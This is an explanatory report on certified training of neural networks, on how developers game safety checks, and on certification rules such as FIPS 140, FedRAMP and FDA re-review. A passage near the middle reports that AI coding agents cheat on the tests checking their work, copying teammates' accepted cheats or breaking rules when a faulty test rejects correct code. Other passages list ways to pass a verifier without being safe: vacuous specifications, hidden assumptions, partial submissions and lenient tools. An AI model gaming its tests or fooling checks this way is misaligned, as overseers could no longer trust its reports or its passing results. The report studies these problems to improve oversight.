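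Normal training computes the loss on the original images. A robust network also needs a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image, but finding that version exactly is as hard as verifying the network. Adversarial training uses the worst version that an attack can find, so it may underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's lower bound on the lead, so it never underestimates the worst-case loss but may greatly overestimate it.

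With IBP as the verifier, training goes as follows:

1. Take a training image and the range of allowed values for each pixel.
2. Pass these ranges through the network to get a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival.
3. Put the bounds into the loss formula.
4. Adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss.
5. Repeat for all the images, many times over.

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a tiny network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The correct class always leads by at least 0.3, so the network is robust, but interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove only that the lead is at least −0.6. The loss at the true worst case is ln(1 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.55, while the IBP loss is ln(1 + e^(0.6)) = 1.04. Certified training therefore keeps changing the weights of a network that is already robust, because a false alarm raises the loss just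 as a real weakness does.

An untrained network's bounds are so loose that training on the full range from the start rarely works. Developers usually begin with a radius of zero and widen it gradually. The original IBP method, by Sven Gowal and colleagues, also shifts its attention gradually from normal accuracy to proofs:

loss = κ × (natural loss) + (1 − κ) × (verified loss),

where κ falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows.

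### Mixing bounds with attacks

The attack-based loss underestimates the worst case and the IBP loss overestimates it, so newer methods look for something in between. One of the most successful, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

loss = a × (verified loss) + (1 − a) × (adversarial loss).

Setting a = 1 gives pure IBP training and a = 0 gives pure adversarial training. In the example above, if an attack finds the true worst case, a = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 1.04 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.60.

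Much smaller values of a can work well. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 with a similar loss. As they lowered a, the network classified more ordinary images correctly and resisted more attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once a gave the verified loss too little weight.

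SABR, Müller and colleagues' method, instead applies IBP to a smaller box. It first runs an attack to find a version of the image that the network handles badly, then draws a small box around that point and computes the IBP loss for that box alone. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and may range from 92 to 108. If the attack sets it to 108 and the small box is a quarter of the full width, SABR shifts the box inward to stay within the allowed range and checks values from 104 to 108.

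Smaller boxes help because IBP's errors grow quickly from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of multiplications and additions made the ranges 10 to 100 times wider. They also proved that halving the width of the ranges entering a ReLU layer more than halves the average width of the ranges leaving it when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, as they were in trained networks.

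The SABR loss is no longer a sound upper bound, since the worst version of the image may lie outside the small box. The same is true of the MTL-IBP loss whenever a is below 1. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network over the full range. At worst, an unsound training loss produces a network that the verifier fails to certify.

### What the pressure does to the network

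IBP penalises weights whose effects cancel out. Suppose an input affects an output through two neurons, and raising the input by 1 adds 3 to the output through one neuron and subtracts 2 through the other. The output changes by only 1, but IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so it allows for a change of 5. Training can lower the IBP loss by shrinking both effects or by giving them the same sign, even if neither makes the network more robust.

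Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure this in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* with a ratio they call tightness, the true width of the output range divided by the width that IBP computes. In the example, tightness is 1/5. They proved that for a network with two layers and no ReLUs, tightness is 1 for every input only if all routes from any given input to any given output have effects of the same sign.

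This condition rules out some very simple functions. For example, a network with no zero weights cannot have exact bounds on both outputs if it takes x₁ and x₂ and computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Exact bounds on the first output require every hidden neuron to respond to x₁ and x₂ with the same sign, while exact bounds on the second require opposite signs. In a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, a developer who wants exact IBP bounds can choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs that relate inputs to outputs. The developer can avoid this limit by setting some weights to zero, but losing connections restricts the network in other ways.

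These proofs cover only linear networks, but the team's experiments with ReLU networks showed the same tendency. IBP training raised tightness to almost 1, while training methods without IBP barely changed it. Making a network wider also improved certified accuracy, though making it deeper did not.

High tightness isn't a goal in itself. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main training methods under the same conditions and found that for small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. Their developers had applied just enough pressure toward tightness for a powerful verifier to finish the proof. Networks trained for larger radii were much tighter, and reducing the pressure sometimes lowered their certified accuracy.

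Certified training also leaves fewer neurons whose sign is ambiguous, so proofs take less computation. On handwritten digits, IBP training left about a third as many of these neurons as a strong form of adversarial training did. Attacks can also find the worst input more easily when a network has fewer such neurons.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with the loose bounds of IBP often produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds let a verifier certify more of the inputs to a given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bounds, then certified each network with the kind used to train it. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

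| Bounds | Tightness score on a normally trained network | Certified accuracy after certified training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The team proved that if one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best possible network under the tighter bound has a certified accuracy at least as high as the best under the looser one. The problem must therefore be in finding that network. Training improves the weights in small steps, and the tighter bounds make it harder to tell which steps will help.

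One reason is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, a small network might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For any weight w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and IBP finds this exactly. CROWN replaces the ReLU with one of two straight lines below it. If w is zero or negative, it uses the horizontal line at 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. If w is positive, it uses the line x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, so its bound is only w. As w rises past zero, the bound falls from 1 to almost 0. The bound is constant before the jump, so its slope there does not indicate the drop.

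Bounds can also depend on the weights in complicated ways. When training shifts the first layer's weights along a straight line, IBP's bounds change in straight segments. The bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such a function can have many dips where training gets stuck. IBP did better than both DeepZ, whose bounds have this problem but never jump, and hBox, whose bounds jump but don't have this problem.

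Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern with different starting weights and training settings, but they couldn't measure how much each problem contributed. When they tried to repair the tighter bounds, fixing one problem often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

The paradox has exceptions. On one small network that classified pictures of clothes, CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% of inputs and IBP 40.4%. A hybrid method, called simply CROWN-IBP, can use the tighter bounds early in training and then move towards IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found that for a small radius, this hybrid worked best if it kept some weight on the tighter bounds until the end of training, but for a larger radius, it had to switch to IBP almost completely.

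### The cost in accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues allowed 300 training runs per test to search for good settings for each of four methods. The table shows natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, followed by certified accuracy. Where they listed two versions of a method, the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet has 200. The figures for normal training come from Mao and colleagues' benchmark, which used the same network design.

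| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.3% / – | 91.3% / – | 48.0% / – |
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

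At the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP lowers natural accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The network makes 2.3 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as a normally trained one, and the verifier can prove it robust on nearly two thirds of them. At 8/255, the network makes more than five times as many mistakes as the normally trained one, and the verifier certifies only about a third of the images. Users whose images nobody attacks get more errors and no benefit from the added robustness.

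Training a network to be easy to verify reduces its accuracy far less on easy tasks. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP had a natural accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 99.5% for normal training, and the verifier certified 98.4% of the digits.

Developers can also trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. Another version of SABR for Tiny ImageNet reached a natural accuracy of 42.1% and a certified accuracy of 27.4%. In general, at least at small radii, SABR was best for developers who put more weight on natural accuracy, and MTL-IBP was best for those who put more weight on certified accuracy.

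Older methods remain competitive when well tuned. With better settings, CROWN-IBP gained more than five points in both natural and certified accuracy at 2/255 over results from 2020. Kaulen and colleagues found that the older methods' best results depended on shifting gradually from natural to verified loss, a step later researchers had dropped. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 therefore came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

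At 8/255, progress has stalled. The four methods in the table reach certified accuracies within one point of each other. Plain IBP has the highest, which is only 0.4 points above a result other researchers reported for IBP in 2021.

The limit may come from this family of networks rather than from the task. Melis and colleagues report results for SortNet, a network whose outputs can never change by more than its inputs do. At a radius of 8/255, it had a natural accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%, better than any ReLU network in their comparison. But at 2/255 its certified accuracy was only 56.9%, well below the best ReLU networks. A developer who wants proofs may therefore have to choose a different design for each radius.

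### Tuning on the test set

Developers normally choose settings such as the learning rate and the weight a on one set of images and measure the final accuracy on another. In certified training, researchers commonly use the test images for both. They try many settings and report the scores of those that do best on the test images, though some of those settings do best only by chance.

Suppose 100 settings are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest score will be about 1.25 points above the average. Many reported improvements in this field are smaller than that.

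Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set in their main experiments to let others compare the results, so the figures in the table are also inflated. They then repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Every method did worse across the whole range of trade-offs at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Setting images aside leaves fewer for training, which may explain part of the gap. The team concludes that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images.

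Tuning on the test set probably affects comparisons between methods less than it affects the share of images reported as certified. If everyone tunes with a similar budget, everyone's scores rise. But a buyer needs to know how the verifier will do on new images, and one that certified 64% of test images would probably certify a smaller share of those.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

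Two methods from 2026 recover some of the lost accuracy. Both start with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, which is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to verify. They then train a student network of the same design to imitate the teacher, a technique called distillation, while also lowering a certified loss.

CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student so that its values just before the final layer resemble the teacher's. The table compares CC-Dist with training on the same certified loss without a teacher. ImageNet64 contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

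| Test | Natural accuracy, without and with teacher | Certified accuracy, without and with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% → 81.6% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% → 55.2% | 34.9% → 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% → 43.9% | 26.5% → 27.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% → 28.6% | 13.6% → 14.1% |

These figures are averages over six training runs. The gains are larger than chance variation between runs would explain, except for certified accuracy at 8/255, though the evidence is weaker for natural accuracy on ImageNet64. But using the teacher recovers only one to three points of natural accuracy, a small part of the accuracy lost to certified training on CIFAR-10.

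AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's outputs instead of its internal values. The student learns to give the same probabilities for an attacked image as the teacher gives for the original. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached a natural accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 65.1%. Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist in the same software with the same teacher. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 3.5 points higher on average, while CC-Dist's natural accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The comparison favoured AD-CERT because both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8% in this test, almost five points below its published result.

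Careful tuning can matter as much as distillation. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT improved on the best earlier certified accuracy for ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 points, but that comparison left out results from Kaulen and colleagues, who treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant. Their well-tuned MTL-IBP reached 30.7% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet without distillation, compared with 28.2% for AD-CERT, though the two teams didn't train or verify their networks in exactly the same way.

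### More robustness, or only more proof?

On one view of these results, certified training provides a real guarantee that is worth its drawbacks. A more sceptical view is that it mostly provides proof of robustness that adversarially trained networks already have. The comparison between CC-Dist's students and their teachers is relevant to both views. Attack-tested accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a standard set of strong attacks.

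| Network | Natural accuracy | Attack-tested accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

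The last column covers only the first 500 test images, which is why one certified figure slightly exceeds the attack-tested one.

The teachers did better than the students in every case, both on unaltered images and against known attacks. By those measures, certified training made the networks slightly less robust. On Tiny ImageNet, the verifier could certify 17.4% of images for a teacher not trained to be verifiable, which proved about half of the robustness that the teacher had shown in attack tests.

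But at 2/255, the teacher's true robust share could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the student's is between about 64% and 71%. Researchers have broken many earlier defences with attacks that the defenders hadn't tried. The student's narrow range suggests that strong attacks estimate the true share closely, but this may not hold for the teacher, because certified training makes the worst inputs easier to find.

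The sceptical view is probably closer to the truth about robustness itself, because the attacks in these tests are strong and are unlikely to have missed most of the teacher's weaknesses. The proof is still valuable to someone who faces an attacker with more time or better methods than the testers had, and that person may reasonably accept losing seven points of natural accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255 the loss is 23 points, and the student misclassifies 45% of unaltered images, an error rate that would be acceptable in few applications.

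On CIFAR-10, a rule that accepted only proofs and required certified accuracy of, say, 30% would reject the teacher and pass the student at either radius. In the earlier model, retraining counts as a redesign. Its drawbacks include the lost accuracy, and the network's users bear much of that loss.

### How small these networks are

The network in most of these experiments has seven layers and, for CIFAR-10, about 17 million weights, while the largest openly released language models have around a trillion. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and a radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by less than 1% of the colour scale. Even at this size, verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues cut this to 208 hours by lowering the limit to 100 seconds, and the same settings still came out best.

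Guarantees have also been weaker on harder tasks. At the same radius of 1/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy falls from 27.6% on Tiny ImageNet to 14.1% on ImageNet64, which has five times as many classes.

Certified training is hard to use on frontier models because of their size, and also because it requires a precise description of the allowed inputs and the correct output for each. An image classifier, for example, should still answer "frog" for every slightly altered version of a frog picture. But a user can rephrase a request to a language model in countless ways, and nobody has a formula for identifying which rephrasings change what a safe answer would be.

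## Passing a check without becoming safer

Gaming a check means raising the chance of passing it without making the system safer. A workaround can look similar. Cilium's developers wrote one instruction by hand to satisfy the eBPF verifier, but their program was safe before and after the change, and the verifier still examined the new version in full, so accepting it was correct. Gaming also works for unsafe systems, so one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the same trick would have got a dangerous version accepted.

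A developer whose program is safe but hard to verify can also game a check by quietly proving an easier property instead. This doesn't make the program more dangerous, but users can't rely on the certificate, because the developer of an unsafe program could have obtained one the same way.

### How false alarms could encourage gaming

A more conservative verifier rejects more safe systems, which makes it harder to get approval honestly. In the approval model, developers game the check when redesigning their systems is too burdensome.

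False alarms may also make gaming easier to justify. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the verifier rejected 190 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, so a developer whose system was rejected could reason that it was still 79% likely to be safe. Someone who would never knowingly release a dangerous product might evade the check at those odds. If only half of rejections were false alarms, evasion would be much harder to excuse.

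Suppose half of the developers with rejected systems game the check successfully. The number of accepted systems rises from 760 to 880, and the number of unsafe systems among them rises from 0 to 25. The other 95 newly accepted systems are safe, so 79% of the developers who gamed the check were right that their systems were safe.

### Ways around a sound verifier

Unless a sound verifier has a bug, a developer can game it only by changing what it proves or what it examines, or by switching to a different verifier.

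A developer can pass a check by choosing a weaker property to verify. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proper specification also requires the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

A specification is vacuous if it holds for reasons that have nothing to do with what the program does. The usual cause is a condition that nothing can meet. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so a verifier will correctly prove that a bank's software never loses money on any transfer whose amount is both above and below zero. Few people would write that contradiction in one line, but in a long specification the two conflicting conditions can be hundreds of lines apart. Any theorem that assumes both would hold for every program, so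 proving it is no evidence that this one is safe.

Reviewers can catch many weak specifications by trying to prove them for a program they have deliberately broken. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. They can also ask for at least one realistic input that meets all the specification's conditions. It is harder to tell whether the developer meant to cheat. The weak specifications that Feng and Sergey found in benchmarks for verified code were presumably honest mistakes, but a deliberately weak specification could look the same.

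Developers can also add unproved assumptions. The range-based verifier described earlier rejected a safe program that divides 60 by k, because it couldn't rule out k = 0. Many verifiers let a programmer declare that k is never 0, and this one would then accept the program. The declaration is true here. But if the program had set k = n − 5, with n from 0 to 10, the same declaration would have been false, and the verifier would have accepted a program that crashes when n is 5. A developer who lists such assumptions openly lets a reviewer check them.

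A developer can also pass a check by submitting less than the whole system. Interval analysis accepts the small network a − b for inputs between −0.7 and 0.7 but not for inputs between −1 and 1. A developer could get a certificate for the narrow range and then use the network on the wide one. This network is safe on both, but another might not be. A developer could also leave out a component, which may well be the one with the bugs. Researchers who tune certified training on the test images also raise the reported score more than they improve the network.

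If a regulator approves several verifiers, developers can choose the most lenient. This does no harm if every verifier is sound for the same property, because any acceptance is then a proof, and it helps developers of safe systems avoid false alarms. But suppose three checks each reject half of all safe systems and accept 10% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. A developer who needs to pass only one check gets a safe system through 88% of the time and an unsafe one 27% of the time.

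Regulators may find it hard to identify the lenient tools. Most of the practitioners whom Ami and colleagues interviewed about security analysers didn't know of any benchmarks for comparing them, and the others thought the benchmarks didn't represent their own software. Tool vendors may also be gaming these benchmarks. An engineer who worked on one such analyser said that vendors create quite a few of the benchmarks themselves, and include odd cases that their own product happens to find.

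### Buying tools for the certificate

Some companies run a security tool mainly because a rule or a client requires it. Ami and colleagues interviewed an engineer at a financial technology company who believed the company had chosen its analyser to meet a payment-card standard or some other regulation, but couldn't remember which. The engineer said about 80% of the warnings from a tool then in use were false, and the rest seldom concerned serious problems. Another interviewee said a former employer took no interest in security unless the client insisted.

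This becomes gaming if the company picks or configures the tool so that it finds little. Otherwise, the tool can still find real flaws, whatever the reason for buying it. Ami and colleagues list compliance and pressure from management among the reasons for choosing a tool, but not leniency. Their results suggest that few buyers would notice a lenient tool. Practitioners tended to assume that a tool finds everything it is supposed to find, and one pointed out that nobody reports the flaws it misses.

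The interviews also covered developers who deliberately get around an analyser. Most interviewees considered such people realistic but thought company policy and code review would prevent serious harm. Some had seen it happen, though. One said that a member of a six-person team would do it. Another described a team that had bypassed the checks once, under extreme pressure, because the security team would otherwise have withheld its approval. The researchers mention malice, laziness and a low stake in the product as possible motives, and the interviewees added stress at work. False alarms are not among the reasons given in these accounts.

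### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests helps test the idea that over-strict checks lead to gaming. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a new diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. When those involved realised they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, they decided to use software that detected the official laboratory test. The car stayed within the limits during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car produced up to 40 times the permitted amount.

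Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to importing the cars with false statements, and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported. Volkswagen admitted to putting cheating software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

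Strict limits led Volkswagen to cheat, but false alarms played no part. Without the software, the cars would have failed the test, and that result would have been correct. Arguing that the limits were tighter than public health required would be an objection to the property being checked, not to the accuracy of the check, and it could hardly excuse emissions of 40 times the limit.

The motive was the cost of real compliance, and in the approval model that cost alone can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose the check never rejects a safe design (A = 0), approval is worth 10, and cheating gets an unsafe design approved 80% of the time. Building safely then adds only 2 to the expected benefit, so a developer who would have to spend 3 more on the safe design will cheat.

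Volkswagen was able to cheat because the laboratory test was narrow and followed a published driving pattern, which the cars' software could recognise. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results showing large differences between emissions on the road and in the laboratory. Volkswagen then spent more than 18 months misleading regulators about the cause. A test with fewer false alarms wouldn't have caught the company any sooner, but a broader one might have. The settlement accordingly requires Volkswagen to test vehicles in use, with the same type of portable equipment that exposed the cheating.

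Together with two settlements from 2016, the $4.3 billion brought the American total to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. Even penalties of this size deter gaming only if companies think they are likely to pay them. If cheating had earned Volkswagen an extra $3,000 per car, it would have looked profitable to anyone who put the chance of discovery below about 9%.

It can be hard to prove that a company gamed a test. In July 2026, the High Court in London largely rejected claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used illegal devices to make diesel cars look cleaner in tests than on the road. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the judge found some grounds for criticism. In October, the court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

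### Have false alarms ever caused gaming?

There seems to be no well-documented case of human developers gaming a safety check because it kept rejecting safe systems. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since people who game a check have good reason to hide it. But false alarms may lead to gaming less often than we would expect from the incentives. Developers can ignore an advisory check instead of gaming it. The eBPF verifier is binding and has plenty of false alarms, but it is nearly sound, so developers mostly have to use workarounds. The danger of gaming should be greatest when a check is binding, often rejects safe systems and is easy to fool.

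The closest case involves AI agents that write software and sometimes game the tests that check their work. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) gives the tracker's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

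In Vaid's experiments, every programming problem came with a faulty test that rejected all correct solutions, so correct code always raised a false alarm. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break the rules to pass. In the approval model, this is the extreme case, A = 1, in which honest work never earns approval.

Even so, only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Two results suggest that the prospect of rejection mattered. In one experiment, no agent cheated when the record of teammates' work was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail. In another, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a single sentence stating that code that passes the tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, and both had an empty record.

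These results support the idea that agents cheat more when honest work can't pass, but not the idea that distrust of a check makes cheating easier to justify. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, fewer agents copied a teammate's cheat. The rate fell from 86% to 44% for one OpenAI model, from 61% to 32% for another and from 95% to 81% for a third. Perhaps the note made failing the test seem more acceptable.

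The experiments have no comparison group with a correct test, so they can't show how much of the cheating the false alarms caused. A real check would also rarely reject every honest attempt, and human developers have careers and reputations to protect. Not every model responded to the faulty test by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

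## Certification regimes: frozen versions, exceptions and delay

When a law or contract requires a check, a developer who thinks a rejection is wrong still has to pass the check or get an exception, and either can take months. This happens with US rules on encryption software and medical devices, and with MISRA C, a set of coding rules that many carmakers require their suppliers to follow. All of these checks are conservative, though none is sound in the strict sense.

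### When a security patch loses the certificate

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts and signs data. An accredited laboratory tests each module, then the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected.

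A FIPS certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if the vendor changes the code to fix a security hole, the old version stays validated but the new one is not.

| Stage | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor releases the patch | Validated | Not validated |
| Laboratory and NIST check the patch | Validated | Not validated |
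| NIST validates the patch | Normally loses its validation | Validated |

Until the last stage, the patched version has no certificate but probably still meets the standard, so the missing certificate is a false alarm. The certified version has a known vulnerability, so an agency that looks only at certificates will run the less safe product.

NIST strongly recommends patching first and then getting the new version validated quickly. But it leaves the decision to each agency, because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

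The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out a faster route for security fixes. The laboratory confirms that the vendor changed only what the fix requires, then repeats only the affected tests and a standard set of others. Other security-related changes must go through a slower route, which is open only if less than 30% of the module's items in each category have changed (changing two of ten security services counts as 20%). Larger changes require a full submission.

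Many patches avoid the problem because they don't touch the validated module. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, keeps its validated code in a separate component. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* shows that most of the library's known vulnerabilities lie outside that component. Keeping the certified part small lets developers fix the rest freely.

### How long a new certificate takes

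The last 30 validations NIST completed by January 2026 took 348 days on average, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The programme's manager, David Hawes, said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and the goal was to validate modules within days. The NIST laboratory that includes the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year, and Hawes thought the queue would have been much shorter without recent departures.

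NIST shortened the queue partly by checking less. In 2024 it began to issue interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the module-testing company atsec, attributes the certificates' lower assurance to a less rigorous review. In the earlier model's terms, NIST accepted a higher risk of misses to reduce the harm from delay.

Laboratories, as well as NIST's reviewers, contribute to delay. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 183 modules on November 23. Twelve were waiting for a review to begin, eight of which had started waiting within the past month. Over a third of the modules that NIST listed by name were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit documents. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Amazon module recorded at least 826 days on the list, with 43 days in review, 319 in exchanges over comments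 and the rest waiting.

Vendors pay for certification, which ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates can easily cost more than $200,000 for a hardware module, including fees, testing and consultants. Buyers have to wait for the new product to be certified or use an older one. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that certification often takes too long for the industry's needs, and they are building tools to automate parts of the testing and review.

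### FedRAMP chooses the patch

Federal rules require agencies both to use validated modules and to patch their software, but sometimes they can't do both at once. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for reviewing commercial cloud services, has gone further than NIST in resolving this conflict. Under a policy that took effect in January 2025, it generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with a known vulnerability (FedRAMP, 2025).

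Under the policy, a cloud provider can follow an "update stream", which contains the latest patches whether or not NIST has validated them, or a "validated module stream", which contains only validated versions. The provider must tell the government which one it uses by default. If updating would remove a new vulnerability, the provider must update promptly where feasible, even to an unvalidated version.

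In exchange for this freedom, providers must list every module and version they use, and keep evidence that the developers of updated modules submitted major new versions to NIST within six months of release. A provider that uses an unvalidated module from outside an update stream must also publish a plan to its government customers to replace the module or move to such a stream. Independent assessors check these records.

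Whether to patch before validation depends on the risks of waiting and of using an unvalidated patch. Suppose a known hole gives attackers a 2% chance of breaking in each month. Waiting six months for validation then carries about an 11% risk of a break-in. If the patch has a 1% chance of containing an equally serious fault that the laboratory would have caught, patching first is much safer. But if the provider has already blocked the attack by other means, the monthly risk might be only 0.1%, or about 0.6% over six months, and waiting is slightly safer. FedRAMP allows providers to keep the old version in such cases.

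Another stated goal of FedRAMP's policy is to avoid giving providers a reason not to encrypt. If unvalidated encryption counts as no encryption, a provider without a validated module gains nothing from encrypting, at least on paper. FedRAMP also warns that insisting on old validated modules often forces people to keep outdated versions of other software, which may have their own vulnerabilities.

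Vendors responded quickly. Writing for the software company Canonical, Coggill (2025) said in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance* that earlier restrictions had stopped organisations from applying critical security updates. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption libraries, started an update stream because of the policy. Both vendors sell or support certified modules, so they have an interest in looser rules, but NIST's advice to patch first suggests that the problem was real.

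FedRAMP replaced the policy with new rules in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) treats a module from an update stream the same as a validated one. Whether a provider may, should or must use one of the two depends on its certification class, and Class D providers must do so.

### New algorithms still have to wait

In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that a cryptographic module's update stream doesn't cover algorithms that NIST has never validated in that module. This is a sensible safeguard, since a new algorithm is a much bigger change than a bug fix. But it delays the move to post-quantum encryption, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.

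*When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that OpenSSL released two post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate for them about 19 months later. By December 2026, only 23 of 854 certificate records under the current version of the standard covered either algorithm. Ordinary web browsers already use post-quantum encryption, but organisations that must use validated modules may be unable to switch.

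A certificate for OpenSSL doesn't immediately help someone who bought a product with an older copy built in. The manufacturer first has to release a new version, and may need another submission to NIST if the product runs on a system the laboratory didn't test. Hurst points out that an organisation can therefore face a deadline for switching with no approved product to switch to.

### Medical devices and locked models

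For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model on new data can be such a change even if it makes the model more accurate. Manufacturers can avoid the extra reviews by locking the model, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI devices it had authorised typically used locked models.

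Re-review also encourages manufacturers to save up improvements. Suppose a new submission costs $200,000 in testing, fees and staff time, and each small improvement would bring in $80,000. The manufacturer will wait until it has three improvements to submit together, and patients will go without the first two until then. A locked model may also become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

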